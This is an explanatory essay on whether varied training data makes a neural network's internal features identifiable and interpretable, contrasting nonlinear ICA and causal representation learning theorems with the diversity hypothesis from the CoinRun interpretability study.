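# Does diverse training data make a neural network's internal features more identifiable and interpretable?

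## What features, diversity and identifiability mean

Artificial neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights. They come to represent properties of their input, such as the colour of an object in a picture or the language of a sentence. Researchers call these internal representations features. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, researchers try to find the features and describe them in terms people understand. Identifiability theory, a branch of statistics and machine learning, is the study of when data are enough to determine the hidden causes that produced them. Researchers in both fields have claimed that variety in the training data matters, but they mean different kinds of variety and have different goals.

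### From inputs to activations

A network might receive small pictures, each showing one coloured shape, and name the shape's colour. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, enters the network as a list of 12,288 numbers. The first layer computes many weighted sums of those numbers, adds a constant to each, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. These outputs are the layer's activations. The next layer does the same to these activations, and so on to the last layer, whose outputs score the possible answers. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the examples. Developers design the training procedure, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

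A layer with 500 activations turns every picture into a point in a 500-dimensional activation space. A neuron is one coordinate. A direction is any fixed weighting of the coordinates, so a picture's position along a direction is a single number. In some layers the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the axes matter to the computation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such axes a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition* and typically reserve "neuron" for them. In other layers, rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would leave the network's output unchanged, so no single axis is special.

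Calling a neuron or a direction a "red" feature means claiming that its activity is high for red shapes and low for others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that raising or suppressing the activity change what the network does about red. The term has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but that would include odd mixtures such as "cat plus car". It could be any property humans understand, but a protein-folding network might learn to detect a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. Or it could be any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used this last definition and conceded that it is slightly circular. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), "feature" now most often refers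 to the output of one particular tool, the sparse autoencoder described below.

To compare the two fields, we can define a feature as a property of the input that a network represents with one neuron or one direction. A latent factor, by contrast, is a variable in the process that generated the data, such as the colour someone chose before drawing a shape. The idea that networks represent features as directions is a conjecture called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with popularising it. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

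### Superposition, probes and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and must represent three features, "red", "striped" and "large". Three arrows at 120 degrees to one another fit in the plane. When only red is present, at strength 1, the readings along the arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero gives the right answer. When red and striped occur together, both readings drop to 0.5. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so larger layers have room for far more features. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small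 networks trained on synthetic data. In large language models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Neurons can also respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A linear probe tests whether a layer contains information about a property the researcher chose in advance. The researcher records the layer's activation vector *h* for each picture in a labelled set, then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* predicts the label, red or not red. High accuracy on new pictures shows that colour can be read along one direction, but not that later layers use it. The probe may also partly detect a correlated property, such as squareness if most red shapes in the sample are squares.

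A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary *D*, which usually has several times as many entries as the layer has dimensions. In the standard version, training minimises ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, where *z* lists how strongly each entry is active. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises total activity, which pushes most of *z* to zero. If the layer holds sparse features in superposition, the dictionary entries should correspond to them. In practice, however, Barez and colleagues report that retraining an SAE from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its entries. A general feature can also fail to activate where a more specific one has absorbed it, as when a "starts with S" feature does not activate on the word "short".

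### Identifiability and its grades

A statistical model is identifiable when no two settings of its parameters produce the same data. Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*, give the textbook form. Write *p*(*x*; θ) for the distribution of data *x* under parameters θ. Then, for all θ and θ′,

*p*(*x*; θ) = *p*(*x*; θ′) ⇒ θ = θ′.

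Neural networks never satisfy this literally, because swapping two neurons along with their weights changes the parameters but not the outputs. Theorists therefore claim agreement only up to a stated class of changes, and a smaller class makes the claim stronger. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) defines this using latent factors. An unknown process *g* turns factors *z* into an observation *x* = *g*(*z*), and a network *f* turns the observation into a representation. The network identifies the factors up to a class 𝒢 if *f*(*g*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*) for some transformation *h* in 𝒢.

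Two grades of identifiability matter most. Suppose the pictures vary in two continuous factors, a shape's redness *r* and its width *w*. Under component-wise identifiability, the network can reorder the factors and transform each one separately, so its outputs might be (*w*³, −2*r*). Under linear identifiability, it can return any invertible linear mix, such as (*r* + *w*, *r* − *w*). For a shape with *r* = 3 and *w* = 1, the component-wise network gives (1, −6) and the linear one gives (4, 2). If *r* rises to 4, only one of the component-wise network's outputs changes, giving (1, −8), while both of the linear network's outputs change, giving (5, 3). The linear network has lost no information, since half the sum of its outputs is still *r*, and a linear probe for redness would score perfectly on either network. But neither of the linear network's outputs has a simple meaning on its own.

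Identifiability scores are easy to misread for the same reason. Joshi and colleagues show that the fit of a linear probe (*R*²) cannot distinguish a representation that recovers each factor separately from one that mixes the factors linearly. The mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each output with one factor, is meant to distinguish them. Yet when the factors were strongly correlated, it reached 0.97 for a representation that mixed them.

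Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of identifiability in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. Statistical identifiability means that retraining gives the same representation again, up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the factors that actually generated the data. A representation could be statistically identifiable but fail to match those factors in the same way every time the network is trained. When they compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average mismatch was 0.219 of the representation's diameter if they allowed only reordered coordinates, and 0.131 if they allowed any linear map.

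A theorem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives conditions for this kind of linear agreement between models that predict the next word. If two such models assign identical probabilities and a "diversity condition" holds, their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map. For a representation with *M* dimensions, the condition requires *M* + 1 inputs and *M* + 1 outputs. Within each set, subtracting one vector from the others must leave *M* linearly independent vectors. Despite its name, the condition concerns whether the model's vectors span the space, not how many topics, scenes or tasks the training data contains.

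### Four things called diversity

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, offer a convenient way to take "diverse data" apart. Lay the pictures out in a grid, with a row for each colour and a column for each shape, and train on only some of the cells. With four colours, four shapes and two filled cells in every row and column, training covers 8 of the 16 combinations. If each shape can also appear in 8 positions and 12 rotations, that makes 768 pictures. From there, each kind of diversity can grow by itself:

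| Training set | Pictures | Combinations seen | Environments | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 768 | 8 of 16 | 1 | 1 |
| More data volume | 7,680 | 8 of 16 | 1 | 1 |
| More combination coverage | 768 | 16 of 16 | 1 | 1 |
| More environments | 768 | 8 of 16 | 4 | 1 |
| More task diversity | 768 | 8 of 16 | 1 | 20 |

Sampling position and rotation in finer steps adds volume but no new pairings of colour and shape. Filling the empty cells, with 48 pictures per cell instead of 96, increases coverage while volume stays the same. The distinction also matters for real datasets. Uselis and colleagues found that LAION-400M, which has some 400 million captioned images, contains few or no examples of many plausible pairings, such as "melted apple".

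An environment is a setting with its own distribution of factors but the same process for turning them into pixels. For example, the 768 pictures might come from four factories, one making mostly red shapes and another mostly squares, with all the shapes photographed by the same camera. A label for the factory that made each shape is an auxiliary variable, an observed quantity on which the distribution of the factors depends. Task diversity means varying what the network must predict about the pictures, rather than the pictures themselves. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), each task is to determine which side of a dividing line through the space of latent factors an input falls on, and one network must do this for every line.

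Even within the grid, "more diverse" can be ambiguous. If the grid grows from four colours and four shapes to ten of each, still with two cells per row used in training, the network sees more colours and shapes but only 20 of the 100 possible combinations, down from half. Video-game levels are also hard to classify. For *Understanding RL Vision*, researchers trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. All the levels come from one generator, so they are more like additional draws from a single environment than like new factories, but each level also brings new arrangements of objects. A finding about levels therefore may not apply to environments in the theorists' sense.

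### How researchers measure interpretability

An interpretable feature is one whose activity a person can describe and predict. The simplest check is to ask people. For *Network Dissection* (2017), online raters looked at 15 images with the regions that most activated a unit highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. When raters assessed human-written labels a second time, consistency ranged from 76% to 91% depending on the layer. Consistency between raters can be much lower. In the CoinRun work, two researchers judged the features of the same network, trained on 100 levels, and one found 52.5% interpretable while the other found 8.75%. Such ratings also don't capture how a unit behaves when it is weakly active.

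Prediction tests are stricter. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), participants studied 18 reference images that strongly activate a unit, then picked which of two new images activates it more. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct picks, with 50% expected from guessing. Each pair contrasts strong with weak activation, so participants can do well without knowing what activates the unit moderately. Reference images can also be synthetic, generated by an optimiser to strongly activate a unit. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows theoretically that for every unit an observer predicts correctly from such images, the same family of functions contains another that the observer predicts incorrectly.

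Having people interpret features is slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a language model describe each feature and score how well the description predicts the feature's activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to SAEs trained on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. In many settings the scores were similar to those for trained models. A high average score alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the features. Probes need no description because the researcher supplies the concept, but this means they miss any feature nobody thought to look for.

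Interventions test whether a feature affects the network's behavior. The CoinRun researchers edited a network's weights to blind it to buzzsaws, one of the game's hazards, and the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures barely changed. That is good evidence that the feature was real. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the unedited network lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edit must have left the network with other ways of detecting buzzsaws. An intervention can also work perfectly on a feature that no one can describe.

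### Three positions, and a gap between them

Nonlinear independent component analysis is the study of how to unmix independent factors. Theorists in this field have proved that data can determine each factor separately if an auxiliary variable has what *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) calls a "sufficiently strong and diverse effect" on the factors' distributions. *Understanding RL Vision* proposes the diversity hypothesis, an empirical conjecture that interpretable features tend to form at a level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level. Sceptics expect broad training to leave features mixed, because it supplies more rarely active properties than a layer has dimensions, and toy networks develop superposition under those conditions.

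The theorems are about whether features are unique, while the hypothesis is about whether people can understand them, and neither property implies the other. Suppose the machine that draws the shapes has two dials, each of which changes redness and width together. If the dials turn independently, they are the latent factors, and a network that meets a theorem's conditions recovers them, though a person would rather have redness and width. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with an electrical circuit whose temperature, resistance, current and voltage are all meaningful but have only two degrees of freedom between them. A network could correctly recover all four quantities or only temperature and current. Which description is more useful depends on the purpose, so it can't be determined from the representation alone.

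A feature can also be interpretable without being identifiable. Researchers have found a direction along which they can steer a language model towards or away from refusing requests. The feature is easy to name, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found yet.

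## The view that varied environments make latent factors recoverable

The case for varied data starts from a negative result in independent component analysis (ICA). When the mixing can be nonlinear and all the data come from one unchanging distribution, it is impossible, in general, to recover independent latent factors from the observations. Theorists later found that data from several environments can make recovery possible. Much of the work since then concerns how many environments are needed and how they must differ.

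### Why one environment is not enough

Hyvärinen and Pajunen published the standard impossibility result for nonlinear ICA in 1999, generalising a construction that Georges Darmois found in 1952. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain the construction in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. It works on any two measurements, such as people's heights and weights. It replaces each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height. Height and the weight-for-height percentile could therefore be the two independent factors behind the data. But so could weight and the height-for-weight percentile, or any smooth combination of the two measurements, such as height plus weight, paired with the matching percentile. Independence alone can't show which pair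 generated the data.

Linear mixing is easier to undo than nonlinear mixing. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution than the variables themselves, so linear ICA searches for the least Gaussian directions in the data. This fails if the factors are Gaussian, because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation. It also fails if the mixing is nonlinear, because transforming a single factor can give it any distribution.

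Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result for disentanglement, the goal of having each factor affect only one coordinate of a representation. For any two or more independent factors *z* with a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions *h* such that *h*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*, but every coordinate of *h*(*z*) depends on every factor. Suppose one process draws pictures from *z*, and another starts from *h*(*z*), undoes *h* and then draws pictures in the same way. Both produce the same pictures, but a representation that separates the factors of one process must mix those of the other. More data doesn't help, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses, because even an infinite sample reveals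 only the distribution of the pictures.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds per setting. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each input into a few latent variables and learns to rebuild the input from them. The random seed and settings such as the strength of regularisation seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors.

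The theorem covers arbitrary data-generating processes, so it doesn't rule out recovering the right factors from particular data. Real data may have structure that happens to lead a network to them. But that would depend on both the structure and which solutions the network tends to learn, and a good fit to the data wouldn't confirm that the network had found the right factors.

### Two environments in a linear model

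A small example shows how a second environment can help. Suppose two independent Gaussian factors, both with mean zero, produce two measurements:

*x*₁ = 2*z*₁ + *z*₂
*x*₂ = *z*₁ + *z*₂

In matrix form this is *x* = *Az*, where *A* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The columns of *A*, also (2, 1) and (1, 1), show how each factor moves the measurements. An observer who sees only *x* wants to find these columns.

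In environment 1, both factors have variance 1, so the covariance matrix of the measurements is *C*₁ = *AA*ᵀ = (5, 3; 3, 2). For zero-mean Gaussian data, the covariance matrix determines the whole distribution. A different mixing matrix, with columns (3, 2)/√2 and (1, 0)/√2, gives the same *C*₁, so data from this environment cannot distinguish it from *A*. Its factors are the blends (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2, which are also independent with variance 1.

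In environment 2, the variance of *z*₁ rises to 4, while that of *z*₂ stays at 1. The covariance matrix becomes *C*₂ = (17, 9; 9, 5). The two blends now have variance 2.5 each and a covariance of 1.5, so they are no longer independent and the observer can reject them. To find the right columns directly, the observer computes

*C*₂*C*₁⁻¹ = (7, −6; 3, −2).

Multiplying (2, 1) by this matrix gives (8, 4), which is four times the original vector. Multiplying (1, 1) gives (1, 1) again. Vectors that a matrix only stretches are its eigenvectors, and here they are the columns of *A*. This is because *C*₁ = *AD*₁*A*ᵀ and *C*₂ = *AD*₂*A*ᵀ, where *D*₁ and *D*₂ contain the factor variances, so *C*₂*C*₁⁻¹ = *A*(*D*₂*D*₁⁻¹)*A*⁻¹. The amounts of stretching, 4 and 1, are the ratios by which the two variances changed.

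Suppose that environment 2 had raised both variances to 4. Then *C*₂ = 4*C*₁, and *C*₂*C*₁⁻¹ is four times the identity matrix, which stretches every vector equally. The blends remain independent, as does every other rotation of the factors. The second dataset has twice the spread of the first in every direction, but it gives no information about which factors are real.

Parra and Sajda (2003), in *Blind Source Separation via Generalized Eigenvalue Decomposition*, showed that this calculation covers a range of linear separation problems. Two environments are enough to separate any number of independent factors, as long as no two factors' variances change by the same ratio. Factors that share a ratio stay mixed with each other. Nearly equal ratios also cause problems in practice because, as Parra and Sajda warn, the method is not robust to estimation errors. Suppose we rescale the measurements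 so that environment 1 has variance 1 in every direction, and then misestimate the covariance between two factors in environment 2 by 0.05. The recovered axes tilt by about 1 degree if the factors' ratios are 4 and 1, but by 22.5 degrees if the ratios are 4 and 3.9.

### The nonlinear theorem

A nonlinear mixing function has far more freedom than a matrix, and the main theorems ask for more environments. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner gave a general version in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, extended it to noisy data and to a type of VAE that they call iVAE. Both papers start with an observation *x* = *g*(*z*) and an auxiliary variable *u*, such as the label of the factory that made a shape. They assume that the factors are independent once *u* is known:

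log *p*(*z* | *u*) = Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ | *u*).

The factors can still be correlated in the data as a whole. If one factory makes mostly large red shapes and another mostly small blue ones, size and colour are correlated overall but can be independent within each factory.

The auxiliary variable *u* could be the time of an observation, the previous observation, a class label, or a text or sound that accompanies an image. A *u* computed from *x* itself is likely to break the independence assumption, so sorting pictures by a rule applied to their own pixels probably doesn't create valid environments. Class labels may have the same problem, because annotators often choose them by looking at the picture.

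Khemakhem and colleagues assume that each factor's distribution has the form

*p*(*z*ᵢ | *u*) ∝ *Q*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ) exp[Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ) λᵢⱼ(*u*)],

where *j* runs from 1 to *k*. The functions *Q* and *T* are the same in every environment, and only the numbers λ change. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, *k* = 2 and the functions *T* are *z* and *z*². If the mean is fixed at zero and only the variance changes, *k* = 1 and the single function is *z*².

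The proof compares two models that give the same distribution of observations in every environment. Let *z* and *z̃* be the factors that the two models assign to the same observation *x*. In each model, the log-density of *x* is a sum of three parts. One depends only on *x* and includes the way *g* stretches space. Another depends only on *u*. The third is the product *T*(*z*)·λ(*u*), which links the factors to the environment. Since the models agree in every environment, we can write down the equality for a reference environment *u*₀ and subtract it from the equality for another environment *u*ₗ. Everything that depends only on *x* cancels, because the mixing is the same in both environments. What remains is

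*T*(*z*)·[λ(*u*ₗ) − λ(*u*₀)] = *T̃*(*z̃*)·[λ̃(*u*ₗ) − λ̃(*u*₀)] + *b*ₗ,

where *b*ₗ doesn't depend on *x*. With *n* factors, *T*(*z*) has *nk* entries, so solving for it takes *nk* equations and therefore *nk* + 1 environments. The differences λ(*u*ₗ) − λ(*u*₀) form the columns of a square matrix *L*. If *L* is invertible, the equations give

*T*(*z*) = *M* *T̃*(*z̃*) + *c*

for some matrix *M* and vector *c*. A last step shows that *M* is invertible. Any two models that fit the data perfectly therefore agree, up to an invertible linear map, on the transformed factors *T*(*z*).

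The environments must be diverse for *L* to be invertible. Suppose there are two zero-mean Gaussian factors whose variances change, so that *n* = 2, *k* = 1 and the theorem needs three environments. If the inverse variances, which can serve as the numbers λ, are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), the differences from the first environment are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and *L* is invertible. If the third environment has (3, 1) instead, the differences are (1, 0) and (2, 0), which lie along the same line, so *L* is not invertible. Adding more environments that change only the first factor wouldn't help, because *L* can't be invertible if some factor never changes. *L* would also fail to be invertible if every environment scaled both inverse variances by the same amount, because all the differences would lie along the line through (1, 1). An additional environment helps only if it changes the factors in a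 new direction. Khemakhem and colleagues note that *L* is almost certain to be invertible if the λ values are random and independent of one another, so the condition is easy to meet when environments differ haphazardly in every factor.

For ten factors with changing means and variances, the theorem requires 21 environments, and for a thousand factors it requires 2,001.

The result still allows linear mixing of the transformed factors. Khemakhem and colleagues remove this mixing, making the recovery component-wise, under mild smoothness conditions when *k* is at least 2, or when *k* = 1 and the functions *T* are not monotonic, as with *z*². But the mixing can't be removed if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change. Each environment can then be pictured as a round cloud of points with its centre in a different place. Every cloud is still round after a rotation of the axes, so the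 rotated factors are still independent in every environment. Even unlimited variety in the means therefore gives only linear identifiability.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner also prove a theorem that doesn't assume a particular family of distributions. It requires 2*n* + 1 values of *u* and gives component-wise recovery. Its condition, which they call the Assumption of Variability, resembles the one on *L* but uses the first and second derivatives of each factor's log-density instead of λ. They concede that it is the only one of the theorem's main assumptions that isn't weak or natural. Distributions with *k* = 1 never satisfy it, so they need separate treatment.

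Khemakhem and colleagues trained iVAE on simulated data with five latent factors and 40 environments, each with 1,000 observations. The mean correlation coefficient between its recovered factors and the true ones exceeded 0.95, while three kinds of VAE without the environment labels failed to recover the factors. The data were generated to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment shows that a network can find the factors in practice when those assumptions hold, but not how often they hold for real data.

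### When factors cause one another

Independence within each environment is a strong assumption. In a real factory, red dye might soften the plastic and make the shapes wider. Causal representation learning allows the latent factors to influence one another, as described by a causal graph without loops, and aims to recover both the factors and the graph. Environments arise from interventions on the factors. A hard intervention stops a factor's causes from affecting it, as when a worker sets the width by hand, while a soft intervention only changes how the factor responds to them.

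If each intervention affects only one factor, the number of environments must grow in proportion to the number of factors, *d*. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) attributes this lower bound to Squires and colleagues (2023) and proves that about log *d* environments are enough in a linear model when each intervention can affect many factors, even if the affected factors are unknown.

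Their interventions clamp factors, or hold them constant, so that they add no variation to the measurements. For every pair of factors, some environment must clamp the first and leave the second free, and another must do the reverse. Four environments can do this for six factors if a different pair of environments clamps each factor (1 and 2, 1 and 3, and so on). The factor clamped in environments 1 and 2 is free in environments 3 and 4. Environment 3 also leaves two other factors free, so its measurements fill a three-dimensional space spanned by the three factors' columns of the mixing matrix. Environment 4 leaves three factors free too, but only the first factor is free in both environments, so the two spaces intersect in a single line, which gives that factor's column. The observer doesn't need a list of the clamped factors and can infer the pattern from the dimensions of these overlaps.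 Ten environments can separate 252 factors in this way, and twenty can separate 184,756.

Recovering the arrows also requires a baseline environment without interventions, observed at two noise levels. The ratio between the two levels must differ from factor to factor, as in the two-environment example, and the calculation again uses eigenvectors. Lee and colleagues point out that any method needs at least about log *d* interventions, even if it can observe the factors directly. But the reduction in interventions depends on linear mixing and complete clamping. Lee and colleagues suggest applying the method to gene-editing experiments that disrupt several genes at once. Two collections of photographs, by contrast, may differ in many ways without either holding any factor constant.

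*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) makes much weaker assumptions about the interventions, which can be hard or soft, affect one factor or several, and have unknown targets. The mixing can be any smooth invertible function. In the main theorem, each factor is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. The weaker assumptions require more environments, because the derivatives of the factors' log-density, up to third order, must change in enough independent ways across environments. For a chain of three factors, in which redness affects width and width affects the length of a shadow, the paper's formula gives 13 environments, while the 2*n* + 1 rule for independent factors would give 7.

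Ng and colleagues recover the whole causal graph, but not always each factor by itself. A factor can remain mixed with what they call its surrounding parents, the direct causes that also directly cause everything the factor causes. In the chain, redness and width come out separately, but shadow length, which has no effects, can come out mixed with width. A researcher would then have the correct causal graph but might still have a feature that is hard to name.

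*Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) requires the fewest environments, one base and two auxiliary, however many variables there are. In the two-variable case, *x*₁ causes *x*₂ and each has its own hidden source of noise. The difference between the slopes of the log-density with respect to *x*₂ in the base environment and in an auxiliary one is a product of two terms, one from the causal mechanism and one from the change in the noise. Dividing the difference for one auxiliary environment by the difference for the other cancels the mechanism's term, because the mechanism is the same in both. The ratio then depends only on the noise in *x*₂, so it is independent of *x*₁. The corresponding ratio for *x*₁ depends on both noise sources and is not independent of *x*₂. This asymmetry shows which variable is the cause.

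Montagna and Locatello's three-environment result applies when the observed variables are themselves the causal variables, such as a minimum wage and an employment rate, and only the noise is hidden. The absence of causal loops then severely restricts the mixing function. Pixels are not causal variables in this sense, so the result does not show that three environments are enough to find the factors behind images. Montagna and Locatello also contrast their three environments with ICA, where the number of environments needed grows with the number of variables.

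| Result | How factors produce observations | Relations between factors | Environments | What can be recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parra and Sajda | Linear mixing | Independent | 2, if all variance ratios differ | Each factor, up to order and scale |
| Khemakhem and colleagues | Any injective mixing, with noise | Independent within each environment | *nk* + 1 | Usually each factor; a linear mix if only Gaussian means change |
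| Lee and colleagues | Linear mixing | Causal, linear | About log *d*, plus a baseline at two noise levels | Each factor and the causal graph |
| Ng and colleagues | Any smooth invertible mixing | Causal, with additive Gaussian noise | 13 for a chain of three factors | The causal graph; some factors stay mixed with their causes |
| Montagna and Locatello | Observations are the causal variables | Independent noise sources | 3, including the base | The causal graph and mechanisms |

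### What the theorems assume, and what can be relaxed

All of these results assume that the environments change the factors but not the mixing. If each factory also used its own camera, the terms that cancel between environments would no longer cancel. A theorist could treat the camera settings as additional factors, but they would then also need to vary enough to meet the theorem's conditions.

Most of the theorems also need labels showing which environment each observation came from. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, list exceptions, including methods based on clustering and methods for time series such as that of Hälvä and colleagues. Their own result needs no auxiliary variable at all. It assumes instead that the mixing is sparse, so that each factor affects only some of the measurements, and that for every factor there is a set of measurements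 that have only that factor in common. Suppose *x*₁ depends on factors 1 and 2, *x*₂ on factors 2 and 3, and *x*₃ on factors 1 and 3. Then only factor 1 affects both *x*₁ and *x*₃, and similar pairs exist for the other two factors. A false solution that blends the factors would connect them to more measurements, so choosing the sparsest mixing that fits the data rules it out.

Varied environments are therefore sufficient for identifiability under the right conditions, but they aren't necessary, because restrictions on the mixing can take their place. It is less clear whether the sparsity condition suits images, since one pixel may depend on a shape's position, size and colour at once. However, Zheng and colleagues interpret their own image experiments as a sign that the condition may hold in practice.

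These theorems also assume that the mixing loses no information. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner require exactly as many measurements as factors and no noise. Khemakhem and colleagues allow more measurements than factors, as with pictures, and independent noise. With noise, the model recovers a probability distribution over the factors' values. But both papers require that two different settings of the factors never produce the same noiseless observation. If one object completely hides another, no theorem of this kind can show that the hidden object's colour is recoverable.

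The theorems also don't automatically apply to discrete data, such as text. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that theirs did, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof, though their simulations with discrete data still looked promising. The theorems don't cover cases with more factors than measurements either, which sparse autoencoders are meant to handle. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that allowing more factors than measurements and including noise are the only real differences between a probabilistic form of dictionary learning and ICA.

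The hardest assumption to check is that training finds a correct model and fits it perfectly. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the guarantee for iVAE requires a model flexible enough to represent any function, an approximation that can match the true distribution of the factors given the data, infinite data, and training that reaches the global optimum. Finite-sample results relax the infinite-data requirement. In their linear model, Lee and colleagues bound the error in the mixing matrix by a quantity proportional to √(*r* log(*pn*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of observations, *p* the number of measurements and *r* the largest number of factors left free in any environment. Halving this bound takes roughly four times as much data. Detecting a weak causal link takes even more data, and the amount grows with the square of the number of factors.

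For nonlinear ICA, Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives the number of observations needed to bring the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to a constant, it is

*n* = (*d* + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

where Δ measures how strongly the auxiliary variable changes the factors' distributions. Data volume and the diversity of environments can thus partly substitute for each other. If Δ doubles, half as many observations are enough. But if Δ is zero, no number of observations will do, in line with the impossibility results.

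Jiang's simulations matched the predicted effects of *d* and Δ almost perfectly, but not the effect of sample size. The theory predicts that the error falls as *n*^(−0.5), so a hundred times more data should cut it to a tenth. The only improvement Jiang highlights came from a larger network, where the exponent was −0.0014, so a hundred times more data would reduce the error by less than 1%. Jiang attributes the gap to ordinary training, which stops well short of the optimum that the theorem describes. That explanation is plausible, but because the error barely falls with more data, the close match on *d* and Δ supports the formula less than it seems to.

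Even when the environments vary enough to make the factors identifiable, training can also fail to recover the factors if the task is too easy. Time-contrastive learning, an earlier method for nonlinear ICA, divides a time series into segments and trains a network to tell which segment an observation came from. In theory, a network that does this optimally has to represent the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on data in which the average of a single measurement differed sharply between segments. The network identified the segments accurately from that measurement alone, without unmixing the factors. On the same data, iVAE recovered the factors because it had to model the whole distribution of the observations.

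## The view that diverse training produces interpretable features

The diversity hypothesis is a conjecture about what networks learn in practice, whereas the identifiability theorems concern what data can determine in principle. Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah proposed the hypothesis in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), after studying a network trained to play the video game CoinRun. They found most of its interpretable features in a single layer, and only when the network had been trained on many different levels.

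"Understanding RL Vision" argues separately for the two halves of its claim that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if training is diverse enough. The argument for "only if" is that people can probably understand a feature only if it is fairly general, and training that lacks diversity doesn't reward a network for learning general features. An agent that always plays the same 100 levels of a video game can succeed by memorising when to jump, without learning to recognise buzzsaws wherever they appear.

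The "if" half of the claim, that diverse training produces interpretable features, is less strict. Hilton and colleagues expect diversity to be enough very often, because they think a lack of it is usually what stops networks from generalising. They don't expect it to be enough every time, since a feature must also be relevant to the task.

Both arguments depend on two steps, either of which could be wrong. Diverse training is supposed to make a network's features general, and general features are supposed to be the ones people can understand.

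### The CoinRun network and its features

In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin at the end, dodging buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava. The coin is the only source of reward. A generator gives each level a new layout but uses the same few kinds of object and the same rules.

The agent is a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. It sees one 64-by-64-pixel frame at a time and has no memory. It outputs an action and a value function, which is its estimated chance of getting the coin, discounted for delay. Hilton and colleagues trained it by trial and error for about 2 billion time steps, after which it failed about one level in 200.

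They focused on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, each holding one detector's output across the image. To find the important features, they first estimated how much each activation contributed to the value function. If *F* turns the layer's activations *a* into the value estimate, the contributions are

*a* ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇*F*(α*a*) dα,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This formula scales all the activations up together from zero and adds up the effect of each along the way, so the contributions sum to *F*(*a*) − *F*(0).

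The researchers computed these contributions for a few thousand frames and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern defined a direction in the space of channels, and most of these directions lay almost entirely along one channel. The researchers looked at the image patches that activated each feature most and gave it a label, such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" or "enemy moving left".

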